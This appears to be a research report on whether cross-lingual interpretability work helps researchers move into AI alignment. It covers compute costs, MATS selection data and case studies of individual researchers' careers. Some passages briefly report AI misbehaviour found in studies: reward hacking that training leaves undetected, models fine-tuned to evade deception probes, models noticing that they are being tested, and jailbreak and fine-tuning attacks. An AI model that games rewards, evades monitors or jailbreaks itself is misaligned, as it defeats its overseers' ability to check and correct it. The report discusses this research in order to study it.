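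Another gap is experience in training large models. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, researchers fine-tuned a model to state in its reasoning when a hint had influenced its answer, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Afterwards, 6% of its responses contained undetected cheating, compared with 88% without the fine-tuning. The five-language study trained models from scratch, but these were small text predictors, and it didn't use reinforcement learning.

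Cross-lingual studies offer no practice with deception, which is perhaps their most important omission as preparation for alignment research. Ordinary training doesn't push a model to hide how it translates "fleur" into "花", but alignment researchers have to consider models that training has pushed to conceal something.

### What each method costs

The methods that use the least compute need little more than an open model and a graphics card. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on one good card, while Llama-2-70B needs ten times as much. A logit-lens reading takes one run per prompt. Patching takes more, but an experiment like the one by Dumas and colleagues, with 200 prompt pairs and 32 layers, needs only about 6,400 short patched runs.

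Features cost more because the dictionaries are large. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with n features for vectors of length d has about 2nd parameters, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. In a CLT, each feature has a separate output vector for its own layer and every later one. With L layers and n features in each, the total is about

nd · [L + L(L + 1)/2]

so it grows with the square of the depth. The table applies this to Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. It uses the SAE size from Andrylie and colleagues and the 1.5-million-feature CLT that Jin and Harrasse describe.

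| What has to fit in memory | Parameters | Size at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 1.2 billion | 2.5 GB |
| An SAE for one layer | 0.5 billion | 1.1 GB |
| SAEs for all 16 layers | 8.6 billion | 17 GB |
| The CLT | 31 billion | 61 GB |

The CLT is about 25 times the size of the model it explains, and training it takes several times more memory than storing it. Jin and Harrasse's group split it across eight GPUs. Saving the activations it learns from, which are the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer in the model, takes about 131 kilobytes per token, so 100 million tokens fill 13 terabytes. The group's open library, CLT-Forge, stores these numbers less precisely, which makes the data four to seven times smaller and worsens reconstruction by 2–3%.

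Few newcomers need to train their own SAEs or transcoders, because others have published theirs. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 provides both for its Gemma 3 models. The circuit-tracer library and Neuronpedia work with transcoders like these to produce attribution graphs. Jin and Harrasse also link to a public collection of the four 12-layer models from the five-language study, which are small enough to run on a laptop.

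Parallel text is free too. FLORES+ contains professionally translated sentences in more than 200 languages. Belebele, which is built on FLORES passages, has 900 multiple-choice reading questions in each of 122 language varieties. Both suit patching, which needs the same content in two languages. But the FLORES sentences come from English sources, so they have the same weakness as translated safety tests.

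Funding can close much of the remaining gap. For its Winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers fellows on technical tracks a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, that buys up to 8,000 hours a month, in line with the "thousands" that Harrasse and colleagues needed for their models and CLTs. A researcher without such a budget can still do everything except train the largest dictionaries.

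### What a speaker of the language adds

Knowing a language helps most in writing an experiment's prompts and interpreting its results. The English–Chinese comparison of past-tense circuits, for example, depended on knowing how the two languages mark tense. When interpreting results, an Arabic reader can see that the word fragments in Harrasse and colleagues' small models were mostly meaningless, which a count of the training text would not have revealed.

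Labels are another place where such knowledge pays. Someone who reads Turkish would probably have caught GPT-4.1's mistaken label for a mainly Turkish feature.

This tradition is older than the current methods. Barez and colleagues trace the popularity of probing to studies from about 2015 to 2019 that tested whether syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length could be recovered from a network's layers. These are linguistic questions, and the debate over what a successful probe proves grew out of that work.

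Knowing the languages under study is not always important, however. Wang and colleagues got informative results from their interventions using only machine translation, and the native speakers' rewording hardly changed Oppong and colleagues' scores. It would matter more in a study of whether the models understand the questions at all, or of generated answers, where somebody has to judge whether a reply in Twi is a refusal.

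### What MATS selects for

MATS is the best-documented route into alignment research for people from other fields. It runs for 10 to 12 weeks, and MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors. After the winter of 2023–24, MATS announced that it would move away from "such a large interpretability dominance", and in Winter 2025 it reduced interpretability's share in favour of evaluations, oversight and control.

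Interpretability now seems to account for a sizeable minority of MATS's empirical streams (groups of projects under particular mentors). MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an unsigned analysis of Summer 2026 applications hosted outside the MATS website, classes 8 of the 34 empirical streams as interpretability. The count leaves out the stream run by Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind and selects applicants separately.

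The analysis also estimated what mentors valued. For each group of streams, it fitted a model that predicts from an applicant's scores whether at least one stream ranked them as a candidate. In the table, a higher number means that skill is more strongly associated with being ranked.

| Streams | Number | Ranked, of those who applied | Research skills | ML engineering | Software engineering | Mathematics | Soft skills |
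|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 41 of 604 | +0.81 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +1.16 | +0.21 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 11 | 60 of 699 | +0.10 | +0.31 | +0.14 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 59 of 627 | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.49 | +0.15 | +0.46 |

One stream is included in both the first and last rows. The figures are changes in log-odds, so an applicant whose mathematics score was one standard deviation higher had about 3.2 times (e^1.16) the odds of being ranked by an interpretability stream. This is discouraging for someone trained mainly in linguistics, but the estimate rests on at most 41 successful applicants, and a language model assigned the scores. The analysis is also careless in places. According to its text, control streams count mathematics strongly against applicants, but its table gives a slightly positive figure.

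The scoring rules favour a multilingual researcher who has already done some interpretability. Research skills made up half of an applicant's overall score, and that half was multiplied by 1.0 if their experience was directly relevant to the streams they chose, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant who scored 80 out of 100 for research would gain 40 points towards the total with directly relevant experience and 24 with distant experience. A record consisting only of machine translation would plausibly count as adjacent or distant for an interpretability stream, while a patching study across languages should count as direct and could therefore raise the total measurably.

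Applicants' motivation also mattered. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, from the same set of analyses, compared applicants' rankings of AI risks with a reference ordering. Streams ranked 3.8% of the fifth whose answers agreed least with it and 15.1% of the fifth whose answers agreed most. The number of safety courses and programmes applicants had attended barely predicted whether they were ranked. An outsider who shares the programme's view of the risks therefore seems to be at little disadvantage for having no previous safety activities. Someone who considers unequal service to speakers of small languages the most urgent problem may score badly, depending on what the reference ordering contains.

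None of these measures is precise. MATS (2026) reports that the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later assessments, depending on the cohort, and concludes that selection from applications is "fundamentally noisy".

Dhan, who works for MATS, advertised its Summer 2026 call on Corpora, a mailing list for people who build and use language data. This is weak evidence that MATS particularly wants linguists, because DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) carried a similar call to specialists in discrete mathematics. For its largest track, MATS mainly wants people who can run experiments on language models and change course quickly. It gives little weight to formal education, but fellows must be able to explain why their work "meaningfully reduces frontier risk", beyond producing a publication.

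### What interpretability mentors want

In *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, Neel Nanda (2025) asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. Around 32 people entered a five-week online phase, and about eight of them went on to write a paper with him. He values clear writing, scepticism and good choice of problems. He says that five of the eight researchers in one recent cohort had little interpretability experience.

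A cross-lingual question suits a test of that length, since one person can run a logit lens or a small patching experiment in a few days. But it would compete with topics Nanda prefers. He wrote that he was still interested in basic science but had "a higher bar" for it than for studying models' broad behaviour or applying interpretability to practical problems. He listed the backgrounds of 33 people from his four latest cohorts, including nine current or recent doctoral students in machine learning, five former software engineers and two quantitative traders. He listed no linguists, though some of the machine-learning students may have worked on language technology.

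His priorities have since moved further towards practical use. MATS's *Neel Nanda*, which describes his current stream, mentions detecting deception, explaining apparently concerning actions and stopping models from realising that they are being tested. Arthur Conmy, a researcher at Anthropic, wants projects that improve safety tools and confidence in them, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*. Neither description mentions languages. A fellow might still propose multilingual work, because Conmy invites directions that fellows are excited about, and MATS lets fellows in Anthropic's stream pitch their own projects.

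Multilingual work fits more naturally in open-science groups. Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, supports a community whose posts from May 2026 include *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, on stress-testing the safety of a multilingual model. The title suggests work on how a model behaves after further training, which overlaps with safety research even when nobody examines the model's internals.

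### Does this work count as alignment?

A sceptic can accept every finding about shared features and still call the subject linguistics, or basic science about neural networks. Nobody can tell whether a model is lying from the fact that "small" and "petit" activate the same feature. Time spent on this research is unavailable for other work, a risk that Barez and colleagues list for mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They also say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable for the failures that behavioural tests miss, so the doubt extends beyond multilingual research.

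Google DeepMind's interpretability team has adopted a version of this objection as policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems with measurable results. The team accepts curiosity-driven work, but recommends limiting the time spent on it and then moving to a proxy task, a test on today's models that stands in for a real safety goal. It also recommends trying simple methods such as prompting, steering and probes before designing complicated ones.

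In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported this with an example from Anthropic, where simple steering worked better than complex methods on a Claude Sonnet model that could tell when it was being evaluated. He also told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring. This counts against a project that only trains a huge dictionary and counts shared features.

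Cross-lingual experiments can supply proxy tasks for alignment research. Developers want monitors that recognise harmful requests or deception from a model's internal state, and they will train most of them on English. Researchers can test whether such a monitor generalises to Swahili, which matters because Swahili speakers will use the models. The result depends partly on whether the monitor uses features and directions shared across languages, because a probe that relies on a feature active only in English will miss the same content in other languages. A pragmatic approach also requires comparing these monitors with a simpler method, such as translating the request into English and applying the English filter. If that works as well, there is less reason to study the internals, at least for requests. However, translation is likely to be least reliable in the low-resource languages where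 existing safeguards are weakest.

Languages are also useful as harmless test concepts in research on monitors. *Neural Chameleons*, another study by MATS fellows, fine-tuned models to evade probes for harmless concepts, including particular languages, whenever they were told in the prompt that someone was probing for that concept. The models then also evaded probes for deception, which the fine-tuning had not covered. Languages are convenient for this because it is easy to check whether a text is in French but hard to be sure that a model is deceiving someone.

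A probe that transfers perfectly from English to Russian may still fail on a model that has learned to evade it, because translation doesn't test for deliberate evasion. Working across languages is a minimum requirement for a monitor, but meeting it gives little assurance that the monitor would catch a model that is concealing something.

Some defenders reject the demand for a safety purpose. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can work out in advance how the most important breakthroughs will matter, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. That may be true of science generally, but it gives no reason to study languages rather than another subject. An applicant to MATS would do better with the argument from monitoring, which is based on an identified risk and comes with an experiment that could show the worry is mistaken.

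## Researchers who moved between multilingual work and alignment

A cross-lingual study may strengthen an application to an alignment programme, but that doesn't show that anyone has moved from multilingual research into alignment this way. The best available evidence is researchers' own homepages and CVs, together with the dates of their papers. A researcher counts as having moved only if they published first on multilingual technology, then on how a model handles languages internally, and finally on alignment questions unrelated to language.

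Zheng-Xin Yong is the only person with a well-documented career who clearly moved from multilingual research to alignment. Most of the others came to the subject from interpretability, alignment or an unrelated field.

### From low-resource languages to reasoning models

Yong's first research job was an internship from June 2019 to December 2020 on FrameNet, a database that groups words by the kind of situation they describe. He investigated how its categories match up across languages (Yong, 2024, *Curriculum Vitae*). He started a PhD at Brown University in July 2021 under Stephen Bach. From August 2021 to December 2022 he also worked in the multilingual group of BigScience, an open collaboration that built the language model BLOOM. There he led research on adapting BLOOM to low-resource languages, and he and his co-authors published this work in 2023.

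His safety work began in the same year. From May 2023 to February 2024 he did red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) on Aya-101, a multilingual model from Cohere's research arm. He also published the GPT-4 jailbreak paper with Cristina Menghini and Bach in 2023. In 2024 he was joint first author of the study that reduced toxic text in 17 languages by training on English. At Meta he worked on fine-tuning attacks, which undo a model's safety training by training it further on harmful examples, and tried to explain why these attacks carry over between languages.

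*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) investigates why models trained further on mathematics or code reason their way into fulfilling harmful requests, and uses directions in the residual stream to explain this behavior. The paper does not study languages, but it meets the third condition because it applies interpretability to a safety failure.

The papers all studied how training in one area changed a model's safety behaviour in an area the training had not covered, whether that was another language or, in the latest paper, harmful requests after training on mathematics. The techniques carried over less directly. The toxicity study looked for individual neurons, while Yong and Bach used other researchers' method for finding directions. Yong and Bach cite the fine-tuning study that Yong co-wrote at Meta as part of the evidence that fine-tuning changes the parts of a model responsible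 for safety. But they argue that reasoning models fail for a different reason, since these models still recognise that the requests are harmful.

Yong's career is good evidence that the route from multilingual research to alignment exists, but weaker evidence that the cross-lingual interpretability paper opened it. He was already working on safety in 2023, a year before his first paper on model internals. On his homepage, he describes the interpretability studies as follow-ups to the jailbreak paper. He therefore seems to have entered safety by testing multilingual models for harm. He then used interpretability to explain what he had found, which may have made the later work on reasoning models easier.

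Yong has also continued his multilingual research alongside his alignment work. He lists multilingual models and low-resource languages under "Previously", but the dates overlap with his safety work. In 2024, after the jailbreak paper, he published a method for generating training data for very low-resource languages, and a paper on accents in speech recognition followed in 2025. He describes his current work as understanding how reasoning training generalises, both for safety and across languages. On GitHub (yongzx), he gives inclusive language models and responsible AI as his two main subjects.

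When he wrote the homepage he was a fourth-year PhD student looking for a research job in industry. His current employer is not established.

### Alignment first

Clément Dumas, first author of the patching study that separated a word's meaning from its language, came to multilingual work after more than a year of alignment activities. In his *CV*, he lists three hackathons between October and December 2022, on alignment, interpretability and the testing of AI systems. The interpretability hackathon featured Neel Nanda, who later mentored him. In the same months, Dumas attended a one-week alignment camp in France and joined an alignment reading group at his university, ENS Paris-Saclay.

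In October 2023 he joined the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs students with mentors. He and others there tried to apply contrast-consistent search to models trained by reinforcement learning. This method looks for a model's beliefs in its activations without using labelled answers. From January 2024 he studied XOR features, which indicate whether exactly one of two properties is true of a text.

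He then interned with Chris Wendler and Robert West at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. In *About me* (2024), Dumas calls technical AI alignment his main research interest and says he focused on interpretability at EPFL. He presents the patching study as a follow-up to *Do Llamas Work in English?* and does not mention an interest in language technology. For him, languages were a good test case for methods he already wanted to learn.

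By October 2024, Dumas was in the training phase of Nanda's MATS stream. He then moved to model diffing, which compares a model before and after further training. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reported early results from an extension of that fellowship. Later that year, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model's activations can reveal what narrow fine-tuning was about. The most recent dated work is the *Diff Mining* paper, which MATS dates to May 2026. Dumas's current post is unclear.

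The internship may still have helped Dumas. It gave him a published interpretability paper, which would probably count in his favour in a selection process that rewards directly relevant research. It also gave him collaborators, and he kept working with people from the Lausanne group after he stopped working on languages. Wendler says in *Deciphering Deep Learning* that he advised on the master's thesis of Julian Minder, Dumas's co-author on the model-diffing papers. West, who had supervised the language project, is a co-author of both the 2025 paper and *Diff Mining*.

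While still a master's student, Dumas wrote on his LessWrong profile that he wanted a career in AI safety research. Someone who knew only his papers might take him for a multilingual researcher who had moved into alignment, because his cross-lingual study came before his auditing work.

### Interpretability first

Abir Harrasse is harder to classify. She speaks Arabic and French natively, and her best-known paper found that small models fail in Arabic partly because of how they split its words. One might guess she started with Arabic language technology and took up interpretability to explain its problems.

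Harrasse seems to have worked on interpretability and AI safety before multilingual models. Her CV lists research in 2023 on which products a shop should stock and on reinforcement learning, followed by work in Singapore on using language models to evaluate one another. In September 2024 she joined the AI company Martian, where she used mechanistic interpretability to study models during reasoning tasks. She began her internship in Tübingen in April 2025, which led to the multilingual circuits paper. By then she had also contributed to a paper on transferring safety interventions from one model to another.

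In September 2023, a year before she joined Martian, Harrasse was a finalist in a Moroccan competition with a medical chatbot that conversed in Moroccan dialect, and she mentions continuing work on its safety. So her interest in languages other than English came before her interpretability work. But the chatbot was a competition entry, not a publication, and nothing in the record connects it to her later multilingual paper. That paper was also her master's thesis, so her supervisors may have had a large say in the topic.

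The February 2026 version of *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* lists Harrasse under the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Mohammed VI Polytechnic University in Morocco, and Martian. Her contact address is at the University of Toronto, where Zhijing Jin, one of her supervisors in Tübingen, is an assistant professor. In *Bio*, Harrasse wrote that she planned to start a PhD at ETH Zürich in autumn 2026 on how neural networks work, when they generalise and how to make them more reliable. It is unclear whether she has started. Her plan fits a broad definition of alignment research, but she does not mention languages in it.

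Florent Draye, the paper's joint first author, seems to have a similar profile. On his institute's website, he describes himself as a first-year PhD student in mechanistic interpretability, interested in the "world models" that language models develop. He does not mention multilingual work there, and what he did before the PhD is unclear.

### Into the subject and out again

Wendler's work did more than anyone else's to start the English-pivot debate, but he came to it from neither multilingual research nor alignment. His doctorate at ETH Zürich was on machine learning for data indexed by mathematical structures such as lattices, and it extended his supervisors' theory of signal processing. He then worked at EPFL on three of the main cross-lingual studies, using the logit lens, activation patching and sparse autoencoders. His author page in an archive of computational linguistics papers,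 *Chris Wendler*, lists the first and last of these studies.

In his January 2025 research plan for a postdoc with David Bau at Northeastern University, Wendler set out five questions about how training produces capabilities. One was how multilingual representations form. The others concerned learning from examples in a prompt, following instructions, reasoning, and whether researchers could extract new science from AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. He gave making models "multicultural and safe" as an example of what a better understanding would allow, but none of the five questions is about safety.

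Wendler went to Northeastern and has since left academia. He now trains world models as a research scientist at World Labs. If interpretability counts as alignment research whatever its purpose, cross-lingual work led him to a couple of years of it. But in his own account, he seems more like a scientist who studied how networks learn and then went to build them.

Lisa Schut, first author of *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, also seems to have worked on interpretability before languages. In his plan, Wendler credits her and others with extracting chess concepts beyond human play from a game-playing system and teaching them to grandmasters, which is unrelated to language technology.

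### Starting from linguistics

Researchers can also come to interpretability from questions in linguistics. Aaron Mueller did his PhD at the language and speech processing centre at Johns Hopkins University, with a dissertation on how neural language models acquire syntactic abilities. He then became a postdoctoral fellow with Yonatan Belinkov and Bau, working on interpretability and robustness. This was a small change of direction, because his dissertation already dealt with the mechanisms behind syntax. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) had also searched multilingual models for the neurons behind agreement, and he later co-wrote Brinkmann and colleagues' study of grammatical features in Llama and Aya. He describes his aim as making language technology more robust, so he is a second example of the route only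 if that counts as alignment research.

Kirill Semenov, a PhD student at the University of Zurich, has worked on corpus linguistics, machine translation and how models split words. He now studies how multilingual models store facts and lists mechanistic interpretability among his interests. He has moved part of the way from multilingual research toward alignment, but language remains his subject. In August 2025 he gave a talk in Russian titled "Do we need linguists for IT in the ChatGPT era?"

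Semenov also lists "multilingual alignment" as an interest. Here the phrase means agreement between languages, such as whether a model gives the same birthplace for a person in Czech and in Ukrainian. Yong's CV has a similar phrase from his FrameNet internship, where he studied the "cross-lingual alignment" of categories. Searching for researchers who mention both languages and alignment would therefore wrongly include Semenov among those who moved between the two fields, and would misdate Yong's move to 2019.

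One student on a master's course in natural language processing in California has a first degree in linguistics, Russian and statistics, and now works mainly on mechanistic interpretability and AI safety. The student names the paper that found the refusal direction as an inspiration. That paper's experiments used English.

### The cases side by side

The table lists each person's work in order. "Not established" means the person's pages and papers don't settle the point, and "not checked" means nobody looked into it for this report.

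| Researcher | Earlier work | Cross-lingual interpretability paper | Later work | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong | Low-resource languages, then multilingual safety | Toxicity training in 17 languages (2024) | Safety of reasoning models, alongside multilingual work; current employer not established | Multilingual research to alignment |
| Dumas | Alignment projects and interpretability | Patching between languages (2024) | MATS and model diffing; current post not established | Alignment to languages and back |
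| Harrasse | Optimisation, model evaluation, then interpretability | Circuits in five languages (2025) | Interpretability; start of PhD not established | Interpretability to languages and back |
| Draye | Not established | Circuits in five languages (2025) | Interpretability | Not established |
| Wendler | Signal processing and machine learning | Logit lens on Llama-2 (2024) | General interpretability, then world models | Another field to interpretability, then industry |
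| Schut | Interpretability of a game-playing system | Logit lens and steering (2025) | Not checked | Interpretability to languages |
| Semenov | Corpus linguistics and machine translation | Not established | Facts in multilingual models | Multilingual research to interpretability |
| Mueller | Syntax in language models | Agreement neurons in multilingual models (2022); co-author on grammar features (2025) | Interpretability and robustness | Linguistic questions to interpretability |
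| Brinkmann, Ruochen Zhang, Qian, Giang Son Nguyen | Not checked | Grammar features (2025), past-tense circuits (2024), translation patching (2026), translation features (2026) | Not checked | Not checked |

The unchecked careers may include a second researcher who published on multilingual technology before examining a model's internals. Yong's CV lists an "R Zhang" as second author of a 2023 paper on getting models to mix languages within one text. This may be Ruochen Zhang, who led the study of past-tense circuits in English and Chinese, but a common surname and an initial are not enough to tell.

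### How little the cases say about frequency

Among the first authors in the table, Yong, Dumas, Harrasse and Wendler have the best-documented earlier careers, and one of the four started in multilingual research. Even if they were a random sample of everyone who has written a cross-lingual interpretability paper, a 95% confidence interval for the share who started there would run from under 1% to about 81%. They are not a random sample, and Wendler supervised Dumas, so they are not independent.

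The claim that cross-lingual work helps people into alignment needs a different comparison, between two groups of multilingual researchers:

P(moves to alignment | wrote a cross-lingual interpretability paper)

P(moves to alignment | did not write one)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 50 of 1,000 multilingual researchers write such a paper, and 5 of those 50 move into alignment. If 95 of the other 950 also move, the rate is 10% in both groups and the paper makes no difference. If only 10 of the 950 move, their rate is about 1%, and researchers who write the paper are nearly ten times as likely to move. The careers of the five who wrote the paper and moved are the same in both scenarios, so studying only those careers can't show which scenario is true. Yong's is one such career, and nobody has estimated the other numbers.

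Even a large difference between the groups would not show that the paper caused the move, because people who already want to work on alignment may choose an interpretability project for that reason, as Dumas did. The same doubt applies to a lesser extent to Yong, whose safety work came before his interpretability papers.

The record also leaves out everyone who stopped before publishing. A doctoral student in machine translation might spend half a year training sparse autoencoders on Swahili, find nothing clear and go back to translation. Their homepage would probably mention only the translation papers. People don't usually list the fellowships that rejected them either. The table therefore doesn't show whether many multilingual researchers try interpretability and give up, which would mean the route is much harder than the published cases suggest, or whether hardly any try, in which case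 it may be easy but little known.

A count made now will also miss researchers who move later. The translation studies by Qian and Scherrer and by Nguyen and colleagues came out in 2026, so these researchers have had at most a few months to do something else. Yong, who already had safety experience, published his first interpretability paper about a year before *Self-Jailbreaking*. A fair count would have to follow everyone for the same number of years after their cross-lingual paper.

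Homepages are also biased, because researchers often write them for employers. Yong's homepage, which said he was looking for a job in industry, covers reasoning models and safety before low-resource languages. That order may well reflect his interests, but it would also suit someone applying to an AI company in 2025. Papers are better evidence of what people did and when, although they seldom reveal why.

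### Supervisors, laboratories and the rest of the field

Several of these moves are less surprising given who worked with whom. Yong wrote the jailbreak paper, the toxicity study and *Self-Jailbreaking* with the same supervisor, Bach, so he changed subject within the same laboratory. Wendler came to Bau's group from signal processing, and Mueller came from research on syntax. If a supervisor's interests shift, students can move between fields without deciding that multilingual work is a way into alignment.

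In their 2026 talk, Jin and Harrasse present the multilingual circuits paper as one of ten in a research programme that also covers reasoning, conflicts between memory and context, and sycophancy. Mrinmaya Sachan, one of Harrasse's two planned supervisors in Zürich, had already written an interpretability paper with Jin and Bernhard Schölkopf, who had supervised Harrasse in Tübingen. Her next position may therefore owe as much to that connection as to her work on Arabic.

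A shared supervisor can't explain everything, since people also choose their supervisors. Dumas could have looked for an internship in any interpretability group, and the one he found happened to be studying languages. But researchers usually change topic and laboratory together, and their effects can't be separated using the published record.

Changes in the whole field are another possible cause. In January 2025, Wendler noted that open reasoning models had only just become available, after DeepSeek released R1 that month, and planned to study how they work. By October, Yong and Bach had published their analysis of reasoning models, including some derived from R1. Wendler and Yong had come from different fields and turned to the same subject in the same year, as soon as outsiders could examine such models. Many researchers with no background in languages did so too, which makes it harder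 to credit Yong's latest step to his multilingual work.

### Counting people as well as papers

Neither of two related counts shows how many researchers moved between multilingual work and alignment. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at the main conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and found a large and growing gap between English and other languages in safety research. It counted papers by the languages covered, so it doesn't show where their authors came from or went next. Nanda's list of the backgrounds of 33 people he had mentored groups them by earlier job or degree, so a former doctoral student who had worked on Swahili would appear only as a machine-learning student.

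A review of the first kind could answer the career question if it tracked authors over time. It could take everyone who published on multilingual technology at those conferences in 2021, whether or not they later worked on interpretability, and record what they had published by 2026. It would have to look beyond those conferences, because alignment researchers often publish elsewhere. For example, Dumas and his co-authors published their first results on model diffing on the Alignment Forum. Interviews with people who tried interpretability and went back to multilingual work would add information that publication lists lack, such as whether they left because of computing costs, lack of a mentor or loss of interest.
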